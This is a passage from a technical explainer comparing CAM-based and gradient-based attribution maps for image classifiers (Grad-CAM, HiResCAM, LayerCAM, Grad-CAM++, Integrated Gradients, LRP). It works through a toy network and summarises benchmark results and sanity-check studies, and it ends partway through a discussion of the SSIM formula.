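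Reversing the sign of the gradients shows the cells that the ReLU would otherwise remove. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing the content of those regions should make the network more confident in the class. For the small network, the reversed map is [0, 1; 0, 2]. Blackening the two patches it highlights raises the score by 2 and 4. Blackening the bottom-left patch also raises the score, even though the reversed map is 0 there.

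A positive cell means only that the features found there count towards the class according to the averaged weights. Selvaraju and colleagues also write that positive regions contain pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the class score, but this doesn't follow. The top-left patch has the highest Grad-CAM value, yet brightening the second pixel of its top row lowers the score.

A region showing another class doesn't always get negative values. In Cai's example, a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the Grad-CAM map computed from the "tiger cat" score also highlights the dog, while the map computed from the probability does not. As with saliency maps, using the probability leaves only differences between classes. Before the ReLU, the probability map for class c equals p_c × Σₖ pₖ(E_c − Eₖ), where Eₖ is the score map for class k and pₖ its probability. However, the probability map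 fades when the network is almost certain. It failed to highlight an axolotl in a photograph that the network classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, although the score map did highlight the animal.

### Highlighting parts the network cannot use

Suppose the small network's head doesn't use the bottom half of the image, with V1 = [2, 1; 0, 0] and V2 = [1, −1; 0, 0]. The average gradients are now 0.75 and 0, so Grad-CAM gives [3, 0; 0.75, 0]. The bottom-left patch gets a value of 0.75 even though nothing in it can affect the score.

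Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied this failure in theory and in a trained network. They summarised the work for the 2025 IJCAI conference in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*. Their theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer, whose weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are all zero. The filters and the remaining weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell is at least

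((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖.

Here V is the number of filters, and h×w and h′×w′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch under the cell. The bound is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the half the network ignores.

The channel weights come only from the upper half, but Grad-CAM applies them to the whole feature map. The random head weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the weighted sum in an ignored cell is too. The ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem describes this average over random networks, and a given ignored cell stays dark in about half of them. It also applies only before training, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues name as its main limitation.

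The experiment used a modified VGG-16 without its last pooling step. In the first fully connected layer, the weights for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of cells were fixed at zero. Since the upper five rows have large receptive fields, much of the image below them can still affect the score. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, have no influence. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

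Taimeskhanov and colleagues then built two sets of 100 images, each showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen part. For the first set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another. They measured the L2 norm of the map (the square root of its summed squared values) in the unseen part as a percentage of the norm of the whole map.

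Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the first set and 21.6% on the second. A correct map would score 0, and a uniform map would score 49%. Squaring the score gives the unseen part's share of the map's summed squared values, which is only about 5% for the first set. The unseen part was therefore usually much dimmer than the rest, although results varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points on the first set. The images were also designed to provoke the error, since each has a second animal where the network can't see it.

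Replacing the gradients with another source of channel weights hardly helps. ScoreCAM computes its weights by masking the image with each feature map, and AblationCAM by setting each map to zero. They scored 19.9% and 21.0% on the first set. Like Grad-CAM, both apply one weight to a whole feature map, including the cells the head does not use.

### HiResCAM and LayerCAM

HiResCAM, the only method that scored 0 in this test, is gradient × activation followed by a ReLU. In the small network it gives [9, 0; 0, 0]. Draelos and Carin prove that its values are exact for any network that ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, the class score is a linear function of the last feature maps, so each product of gradient and activation is one of the terms the network adds to get the score.

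To measure how far Grad-CAM departs from these exact values, Draelos and Carin trained two networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They had to modify the ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 architectures because the standard versions use global average pooling, which makes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM identical. The average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the exact one ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the 20 classes and two networks. HiResCAM's distance was 0 by construction. In two examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

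The proof doesn't cover VGG-16, which ends in several fully connected layers, and it applies to cells rather than pixels. In the masked network, HiResCAM leaves the bottom 61% of the image dark, although only the bottom 24% has no influence on the score. The pixels in between affect the score because they lie in the receptive fields of cells higher up in the map. HiResCAM therefore correctly shows which cells the head uses, but the upsampled map leaves out some pixels that affect the score.

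LayerCAM also drops the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location if that gradient is positive, and by zero otherwise (*Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification*, 2025). According to *MetaCAM*, LayerCAM's designers wanted to recover the fine detail missing from the coarse last layer. In the small network, LayerCAM gives the same map as HiResCAM, [9, 0; 0, 0].

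HiResCAM and LayerCAM differ when a patch contains evidence both for and against the class. If the last pixel of the image rises from 1 to 3, the first filter's output in the bottom-right patch becomes 1, which adds 1 to the score, while the second filter still subtracts 4. HiResCAM adds these to get −3, so its map shows nothing at that patch. LayerCAM discards the −4 before adding, so its map gives the patch a value of 1, which marks it as support for the class.

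Cai argues that the ReLU belongs after the sum, as in Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, but the results on ImageNet favour this only slightly. Cai measured how much ResNet-50's confidence drops when the map is used to dim the less important parts of the photograph. Confidence dropped by 13.84% with Grad-CAM, by 14.26% with a version that applies the ReLU before the sum, and by 67.35% with random channel weights. The version with the earlier ReLU is the same as LayerCAM at this layer of ResNet-50, because activations there cannot be negative.

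### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ goes back to one weight per channel. It was meant for photographs with several objects of the same class, where a plain average of the gradients may not capture every location's importance. To compute a channel's weight, it discards the negative gradients in the feature map, multiplies each positive gradient g by its own factor, and adds up the results. Most implementations compute this factor with a formula that simplifies to 1/(2 + T × g), where T is the sum of the map's activations.

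Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, found that these factors are usually close to one half. For one photograph run through VGG-16, they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, and results for 10,000 other images were similar. Rescaling the map cancels a nearly constant factor, so Grad-CAM++ reduces to Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero.

Lerma and Lucas also dispute the derivation of the factors. There are far more unknowns than equations, so the equations don't determine the factors. The derivation then treats the factors as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x.

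They also object that the factors can become enormous when T × g is close to −2, and they recorded values above a million. This matters less than it seems, because activations after a ReLU can't be negative. The denominator can therefore approach zero only when the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients.

Lerma and Lucas multiplied each of 4,219 photographs by its heatmap, recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and averaged the ratios between methods. With gradients of the class score, the probability was 1.24 times that of Grad-CAM for Grad-CAM++ and 1.16 times for the version with positive gradients. The direct ratio between Grad-CAM++ and the positive-gradient version was 1.06 with score gradients and 1.01 with probability gradients. The two methods can therefore fairly be called "practically equivalent" with probability gradients,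 but the factors in Grad-CAM++ still make a small difference with score gradients.

In the small network, the positive gradients average 1 in the first feature map and 0.25 in the second. The resulting map is positive everywhere:

| Patch | True contribution | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM and LayerCAM | Grad-CAM with positive gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 9 | 3.5 | 9 | 4.25 |
| Top-right | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
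| Bottom-left | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Bottom-right | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rescaled to a maximum of 1, the last column becomes 1, 0.12, 0.29 and 0.24. Grad-CAM++ gives 1, 0.10, 0.29 and 0.21, almost the same. All the weights and activations are zero or positive, so neither method can produce a negative value for the final ReLU to remove. As a result, the patch that most lowers the score appears to support the class.

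This tendency to highlight more of the image may explain part of the advantage that Lerma and Lucas measured, since a larger bright area leaves more of the photograph visible. Grad-CAM++ showed no advantage in other tests. On ResNet-50, Cai's measure of lost confidence was 14.27% for Grad-CAM++, slightly worse than Grad-CAM's 13.84%. In the masked VGG-16, 28.8% of the Grad-CAM++ map fell in the unseen part, compared with 22.7% for Grad-CAM.

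Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found Grad-CAM++ generally worse and less stable. They tested it on a ResNet-50 and on smaller networks, some trained to imitate the ResNet-50. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGradCAM gave very similar results. This similarity is weak evidence about how much averaging the gradients degrades the map, because both architectures use global average pooling. If the maps come from the layer just before the pooling, all three formulas give the same result.

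### The case for averaging

Averaging the gradients over locations at the last layer introduces no error in networks that use global average pooling there, such as the standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. The error mainly affects networks like VGG-16, whose head treats locations differently.

Cai's defence of averaging the gradients also applies to VGG-16. Individual gradients may be noisy or close to zero, while the activations reliably preserve the layout of the image, and averaging the gradients keeps more of that layout. However, each cell's value is then no longer its fair share of the score, which Cai defines as its Shapley value, the cell's average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the cells. Gradient × activation equals the Shapley value if the layers above are approximated as linear.

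That condition matters because several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them are not linear. If a cell's effect on the score has levelled off, gradient × activation misses the cell, just as input × gradient misses a pixel whose effect has levelled off. Averaging the gradients over the map may still show that the feature counts towards the class, so it could cause less error than gradient × activation in such a network.

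The direct evidence that averaging reduces noise is weak. Selvaraju and colleagues also took the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average. They suggest that the maximum is less robust to noise, but the localisation error rose only from 59.65% to 59.96%. Using the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error to 58.19%, although the maps looked slightly worse.

The clearer benefit is in finding objects. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with outlines of the objects, choosing the best cutoff for each method, class and network. They measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the area covered by either. Grad-CAM scored 29.4% against HiResCAM's 28.9% on one network, and 31.8% against 29.1% on the other. They also asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's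 map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object.

Draelos and Carin don't count this as evidence that Grad-CAM explains the network better, because classifiers often rely on only a small part of an object. They suggest Grad-CAM may be a useful starting point for segmentation. For sensitive applications that need a trustworthy explanation, they recommend CAM on a network with global average pooling, or HiResCAM on one that ends in a single fully connected layer.

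## Do the two methods differ, or only the layers they are applied to?

A saliency map uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which is computed back through every layer. Grad-CAM usually stops at the last convolutional layer, so its gradient passes only through the layers after that one. In a ResNet, these are one pooling step and one linear layer. A study that compares the two methods at their usual layers therefore changes both the formula and the layer. If Grad-CAM locates the object more often, its formula may be better, or late feature maps may separate objects well with any formula.

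Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, split the network into f_pre, which turns the image into feature maps, and f_explain, which turns the feature maps into a class score. An attribution method treats f_pre as fixed preprocessing and divides the score among the inputs of f_explain. For a saliency map, f_pre leaves the image unchanged and f_explain is the whole network. For Grad-CAM, f_pre contains all the convolutional layers. Either formula works at any split, so researchers can compare the two methods at the same layer.

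### One procedure with different settings

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) describe many gradient-based maps as two steps, extraction and aggregation, applied at any chosen layer. For extraction, they imagine inserting a layer that changes nothing, because it adds 0 to every channel or multiplies every channel by 1. Each channel uses the same 0 or 1 at all locations, so the gradient with respect to that number is a sum with one term per location. Extraction collects these terms. If gₖ(i, j) is the gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), then the term for channel k at location (i, j) is gₖ(i, j) when the layer adds 0, and gₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j) when it multiplies by 1.

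The aggregation step combines the terms from all channels at a location into a single number. Taking the largest absolute value of the gradients gives the gradient magnitude, which is the saliency map at the input layer. Summing the products of the gradients and activations gives gradient × activation, which is input × gradient at the input layer.

Grad-CAM doesn't quite fit this scheme, because it averages each channel's gradients before multiplying. If global average pooling directly follows the chosen layer, the averaging changes nothing, whatever comes after the pooling, because every cell in a channel affects the pooled value equally and so has the same gradient. In that case, Grad-CAM is gradient × activation with the negative values removed.

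In the small network, the top-left cell has gradients of 2 and 1, so its gradient magnitude is 2. The table shows the share of each map's positive total that falls in the top-left patch, the only patch that supports the class.

| Formula | Map at the feature maps | Share in the top-left patch | Share if computed at the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | [2, 1; 1, 1] | 0.40 | 0.50 |
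| Gradient × activation | [9, −2; −1, −4] | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | [3.5, 0; 0.5, 0] | 0.88 | none (blank map) |

When applied to the pixels, Grad-CAM has only one channel to weight, the grey image. The 16 gradients average −0.125, so the weighted image has no positive values and the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. If every head weight changed sign, the average would be +0.125 and the map would be a dim copy of the image. For a colour photograph, Grad-CAM has three weights, one per colour channel, and uses the same three at every pixel. The small network is too shallow to show how the other two formulas behave at the pixels of a deep network, where the gradients are noisy.

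### Each method at its best layer

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the pointing game on the 4,952 test images of VOC07, using maps from several layers of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, at its best layer. The difficult images are those in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image.

| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
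|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 74.0 |
| Gradient × activation | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| Gradient magnitude | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3 | 67.9 | 75.8 | 53.0 |

Grad-CAM and gradient × activation both did best at the end of the convolutional layers, where their accuracies differed by at most half a point. This is expected on ResNet-50, because the pooling that immediately follows makes the gradients the same at every location, so the two formulas differ only in the ReLU. VGG-16 is more informative because its gradients can vary between locations, yet averaging them hardly changed how often the map's peak landed on the object.

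On VGG-16, the gradient magnitude matched Grad-CAM over all images when taken from the last convolutional layer. On the difficult images, it did best at an earlier layer but still scored 7.6 points below Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, it did best at the second of the four stages. At the last stage, pooling makes all the gradients in a channel equal, so the map is flat and has no peak.

A saliency map computed at Grad-CAM's layer still differs from Grad-CAM because it uses only the gradient magnitude and leaves out the activations, which carry much of the information about where the object is. Input × gradient is therefore the fair method to compare with Grad-CAM.

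Draelos and Carin also used the same layer for both methods when they compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, which is gradient × activation followed by a ReLU. Grad-CAM overlapped slightly better with the object outlines on average, but on their DenseNet variant HiResCAM did better for 9 of the 20 classes, including birds (31.4% against 25.4%). They also point out that HiResCAM applied to the pixels is input × gradient. They describe HiResCAM maps as clean and specific to the class, and input × gradient maps as too noisy for that, although the two methods differ only in the layer used.

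### Grids of four photographs

Rao and colleagues used a test that scores the whole map, whereas the pointing game uses only its highest point. They joined four ImageNet photographs, each classified by the network with a confidence of at least 0.99, into a 2×2 grid 448 pixels wide. For each of the four classes, the localisation score is the sum of the map's positive values within that class's photograph, divided by their sum over the whole grid. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

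The researchers computed maps for each method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the coarse maps to the size of the grid. The 500 grids gave them 2,000 maps for each method and layer. The original study used VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele extended it to seven convolutional networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

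In gradient-based maps computed at the pixels, positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the target photograph in the grid as inside it. Input × gradient improved steadily with depth and localised about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM scored poorly except near the last layer. At the pixels of VGG-19, its median score was below the 0.25 of a uniform map, and its maps seemed to follow the edges in all four photographs. The trends with depth were similar across the seven networks.

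The plain gradient again did not match Grad-CAM. At the last layer of VGG-19, its maps stayed noisy and showed a checkerboard pattern, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the max-pooling step that follows. In the five networks with global average pooling, its maps were uniform.

A low score on these grids doesn't prove that a map is wrong. In one grid, two photographs show different breeds of dog, and the network's score for one breed also responds to features of the other dog. A map that marks both dogs loses points, although it may describe the network correctly. Choosing only confidently classified photographs makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

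### When the second dog cannot matter

Rao and colleagues also built a version of the grid, called DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect its score. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, but a map for the top-left score should still leave the bottom-right photograph dark. They made 1,000 such grids and tested both corners, which again gave 2,000 maps for each method and layer.

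Input × gradient and the plain gradient scored almost perfectly at every layer. The test guarantees this result, because the gradient is zero in any photograph that has no connection to the score. The small errors at later layers came from upsampling, which blends values across the borders between photographs.

Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the class, the same error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in their masked VGG-16. If the two photographs activate the channels equally and the other two don't activate them, half the map falls on a photograph that cannot affect the score. LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradients, avoided the error.

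Marking both dogs would be correct on an unmodified ResNet, because it pools over the whole image and the second dog adds to the score for "dog". DiFull gives each location its own head, so the second dog does not affect the score and marking it is an error. Rao and colleagues warn that this error could matter in practice for models that learn to rely on one fixed region of the image.

DiFull is easy to pass. A map would get a perfect score if it covered the whole target photograph evenly, or if it marked only a patch of sky in it. DiFull can therefore expose an error but can't show which of two passing methods is better. DiPart is a milder version in which the convolutional layers can still use information from across the borders, and its results were similar. The gradient-based scores fell slightly towards the input pixels, where the receptive fields overlap neighbouring photographs.

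### Why Grad-CAM fails at early layers

Rebuffi and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 suggest that taking Grad-CAM from an earlier layer, which people sometimes do to get a finer map, loses too much accuracy to be worthwhile. At most layers, Grad-CAM scored below the baseline of always pointing at the centre, which scored 69.6% on all images and 42.4% on the difficult ones. It did worse than the other methods at every layer except the last convolutional one.

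Their explanation is that early channels respond to features that different classes share, and averaging the gradient removes the information that could separate those classes. Suppose an early channel responds to fur, and a photograph shows a cat and a dog. The gradient of the "tiger cat" score could be positive at the cat's fur and negative at the dog's, because the layers above can depend on the surroundings. Averaging gives both patches of fur the same weight, and the channel's activations can't separate the animals because it responds to both. At the last layer, some channels respond mainly to cats, so a single weight per channel is enough.

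Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to test whether features become more specific to a class with depth. Accuracy generally rose with depth on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the averaging as a cause.

LayerCAM allows a more direct comparison because it keeps the gradient at each location instead of averaging. In Rao and colleagues' grids, its maps at the input pixels of VGG-19 didn't follow the edges in every photograph, but they were weak and noisy, much like those of input × gradient. Leaving out the averaging therefore removes one problem at early layers but exposes the map to noise in the gradients.

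### Smoothing the pixel-level map

If noise is the main problem at the pixels, removing it should close much of the gap to Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues tried this with input × gradient and with Integrated Gradients, a related method that also looks at weaker versions of the image. It moves in a straight line from a baseline image x′, often black, to the real image x. Along the way it averages the gradient, and it multiplies the result by the change in the pixel:

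IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows the benefit of Integrated Gradients. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, but between 0 and 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the function's whole output. In the small network, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same map as input × gradient, because without constant terms the same ReLUs stay active however much the image fades.

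Rao and colleagues then blurred the finished map using a Gaussian window K pixels wide with a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG-19 with K = 257, smoothed Integrated Gradients at the input pixels localised better than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, even though Integrated Gradients covers the whole network.

Blurring helps because the maps contain both positive and negative values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the target photograph have values of 3 and −2, and two in another photograph have 2 and −3. The target has 3/5 of the positive total. Averaging each pair gives 0.5 in the target and −0.5 in the other photograph, so the target now has all of the positive total.

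The same effect holds exactly in the small network, because summing input × gradient over a patch gives the patch's true contribution. Rao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for larger ReLU networks. If the network's features depend mostly on small regions, summing these values over such a region gives roughly that region's share of the score, apart from constant terms.

A saliency map can't gain much from blurring. Its values are absolute, so none of them cancel, and each photograph's share of the brightness changes only where brightness spreads across a border.

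Smoothing also made the pixel-level method succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM more often. On VGG-19, with K = 129, the rank correlation between the localisation scores of Integrated Gradients at the pixels and Grad-CAM at the last layer rose from 0.30 to 0.78. On ResNet-152, it rose from 0.16 to 0.48. These correlations compare only scores, and two maps could receive similar scores while highlighting different parts of the target photograph. However, the maps also look alike in the examples Rao and colleagues show.

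Smoothing improved input × gradient on VGG-19 but not on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which the ResNets use and the standard VGG-19 doesn't. Batch normalisation centres each channel's values on zero. Suppose an activation of 3 is multiplied by a weight of 2 and contributes 6. If the channel's average is 5, centring turns the 3 into −2, which contributes −4, and a constant of 10 makes up the difference. Input × gradient leaves out constants, so the signs of its values no longer reliably show which regions support the class, and blurring can't separate those regions from the rest.

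When the researchers added batch normalisation to VGG-19, smoothing no longer gave a systematic improvement, as they had already found with VGG-11. Integrated Gradients still improved on ResNet-18. One possible reason is that its values always add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, so constants can't account for part of the total.

Blurring a finished map, unlike SmoothGrad, needs no extra passes through the network. Rao and colleagues compared the two on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, using 15 noisy copies per image for SmoothGrad and its best noise level between 1% and 30%. Blurring localised better in every case except input × gradient on ResNet-18.

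With K = 129, the smoothed pixel-level maps were somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's, so they lost their main attraction, sharpness. The blur also spreads across borders, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores. A window of 257 pixels suits a test in which every target is a 224-pixel square, but it would probably blur a small object in an ordinary photograph into its surroundings.

One pixel-level method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), localised well without smoothing. LRP passes the score back one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs according to their contributions. Rao and colleagues mainly used a version that ignores negative contributions in most convolutional layers, and it scored highly at all three depths. They suggest that this rule preserves the signs from the last layers down to the pixels, so the pixel-level map keeps those layers' good localisation. When they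 counted negative contributions almost as much as positive ones, pixel-level localisation was poor.

They also built a network for DiFull with two added units whose effects always cancel. Its outputs are unchanged, yet LRP moved nearly all the relevance to photographs that cannot affect the score. LRP therefore achieves its good localisation at the pixels by leaving out part of the computation.

### Vision transformers

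Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. In every block of the network, an attention step lets each token take in information from the others. The original design adds a class token, from which the head computes the class scores. There are no convolutional feature maps, so anyone applying Grad-CAM has to choose a set of tokens to use instead and arrange them in a grid.

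*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, most of which don't fully explain how they adapted it. It lists six places in a transformer block that could supply the activations. A common choice is the normalisation step before the attention, which Wall and colleagues think preserves location better than later steps in the block. This advantage is limited in the last block, because its tokens have already exchanged information in every earlier block.

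The choice of layer can also leave Grad-CAM with a blank map. If the classification head uses only the class token, the patch tokens cannot affect the score after the last attention step, so their gradients are zero from that point on. "The last block" is therefore too vague a description of where a Grad-CAM map comes from, because the block includes layers both before and after that step.

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare Grad-CAM with pixel-level methods on vision transformers, but they apply each method only at its usual layer. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares Grad-CAM at a normalisation layer in the last block with saliency maps and Integrated Gradients at the pixels. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, seven of them vision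 transformer variants, and found that method rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers.

In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest on most networks when judged by bounding boxes. A stricter test against pixel-level outlines showed that much of this lead arose because the box test was too lenient to tell the methods apart. Any lead that remains could come from Grad-CAM's formula or from the later layer it is applied to. Finding out which would require a test like Rao and colleagues', with both methods applied to the same tokens.

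## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned and on the class asked about?

A map can fall on the object in a photograph without reflecting anything the classifier has learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, traces the outline of a bird without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared such outlines with attribution maps of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and found some strikingly similar. They proposed two tests. One replaces the network's learned weights with random values, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

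### Randomising the weights

In cascading randomisation, the researchers randomise the layers one by one, from the layer that produces the class scores down to the first layer, so more of the network is random at each step. In independent randomisation, they randomise one layer and leave the others as trained. After each change, they recompute the map and compare it with the original.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They used four measures of similarity:

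- **Signed rank correlation** compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels.
- **Absolute rank correlation** does the same after dropping the signs.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps in small windows, here 5 pixels wide.
- **HOG similarity** compares the directions of the edges in blocks of 16×16 pixels.

Saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU, hardly changed in any of the networks. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of the guided map and the enlarged Grad-CAM map. Randomising single layers gave similar results. For an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with completely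 random weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that randomising only the last layer left the guided map identical, although that layer determines the predicted class.

The result for input × gradient depended on the similarity measure. The bird's outline was still visible after several randomisation steps, so absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity still showed a resemblance to the original map. But the signs were scrambled, so signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the bird also stayed visible in VGG-19, whichever single layer was randomised.

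The outline comes from the pixel values in the product, which stay the same whatever the weights are. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the input. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell by almost half.

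### Training on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the maps from these networks with those from normally trained networks on the same test images.

Saliency maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided maps also changed, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit. Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients maps kept the digit's shape even though many of their values changed sign, so someone looking only at the picture could take them for sensible explanations.

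*Trustworthy Machine Learning* states that a network trained on shuffled labels should give irrelevant maps. This claim seems too strong for MNIST. To memorise a wrong label, the network has to tell one image from another, and the digit is the only thing it can use to do so. A faithful map could therefore still highlight the digit, although it should probably emphasise different strokes.

### Why a guided map survives randomisation

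*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* argues that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a more general version for a network with one hidden layer and many random filters. They assume only that the filters average zero and favour no direction, whereas the earlier result required normally distributed weights.

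Suppose hidden cell i has filter wᵢ and weight vᵢ for the class. The cell is active if wᵢ·x is positive, where x is the image. The plain gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over all active cells, and the guided map is the same sum over only the active cells with positive vᵢ.

Every active filter has a positive wᵢ·x, so it points within 90 degrees of x. The filters' components at right angles to x point in all directions and cancel on average. Their components along x all have the same sign and add up, so the guided map approaches a scaled copy of the image. In the plain gradient, positive and negative values of vᵢ make the components along x cancel too, which leaves noise. Drawing new random weights changes which filters enter the guided sum, but the sum still points along x.

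Real guided maps look more like line drawings than copies of the photograph. To explain how edges can arise in a map, Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform region, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

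A saliency map can mark an edge even when the filter has learned nothing. For example, applying the arbitrary filter [−2, 1] to a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 gives −1, −1, 3, −5 and −5. Only the 3, where the brightness jumps, passes the ReLU. If the score is the sum of the ReLU outputs, its gradient is 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0, which is nonzero only at the two pixels beside the edge.

With a single layer and a positive head weight, the plain gradient marks the edge as well as guided backpropagation does. In deeper networks, the random layers above send both positive and negative signals back to the edge, and these can cancel in the plain gradient but not in guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues offer this explanation for deeper networks only as a possibility, and it is less certain than the single-layer analysis.

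### Why multiplying by Grad-CAM changes so little

Guided Grad-CAM's failure is surprising because one of its two factors, Grad-CAM, does respond to randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues don't analyse the product separately, but the multiplication may explain the failure. The product is zero wherever the guided map is zero, which is over much of the image. Elsewhere, Grad-CAM can change the brightness of the guided map's edges but not their position.

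Suppose a row of six pixels has the guided values 0, 8, 0, 0, 4, 0. The Grad-CAM values before and after randomisation are in exactly opposite order:

| | Grad-CAM | Product with the guided map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 7.2, 0, 0, 2.4, 0 |
| Random weights | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0, 4.8, 0, 0, 3.6, 0 |

The rank correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps is −1, but between the two products it is 1, because the same two edges appear in both, in the same order of brightness. Local measures such as SSIM and HOG also respond mainly to fine detail, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map changes little across a window of 5 pixels.

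This explanation holds only if Grad-CAM stays positive over most of the object. If randomisation sets the map to zero on the left half of the row, the edge with value 7.2 disappears from the product. How often that happens depends on how much of the photograph Grad-CAM sets to zero, which Adebayo and colleagues don't report.

Grad-CAM itself also changed less on one measure than its pass suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed as high as that of the two guided methods. Part of this similarity may come from how SSIM works. For two maps A and B, the score in each window is

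(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

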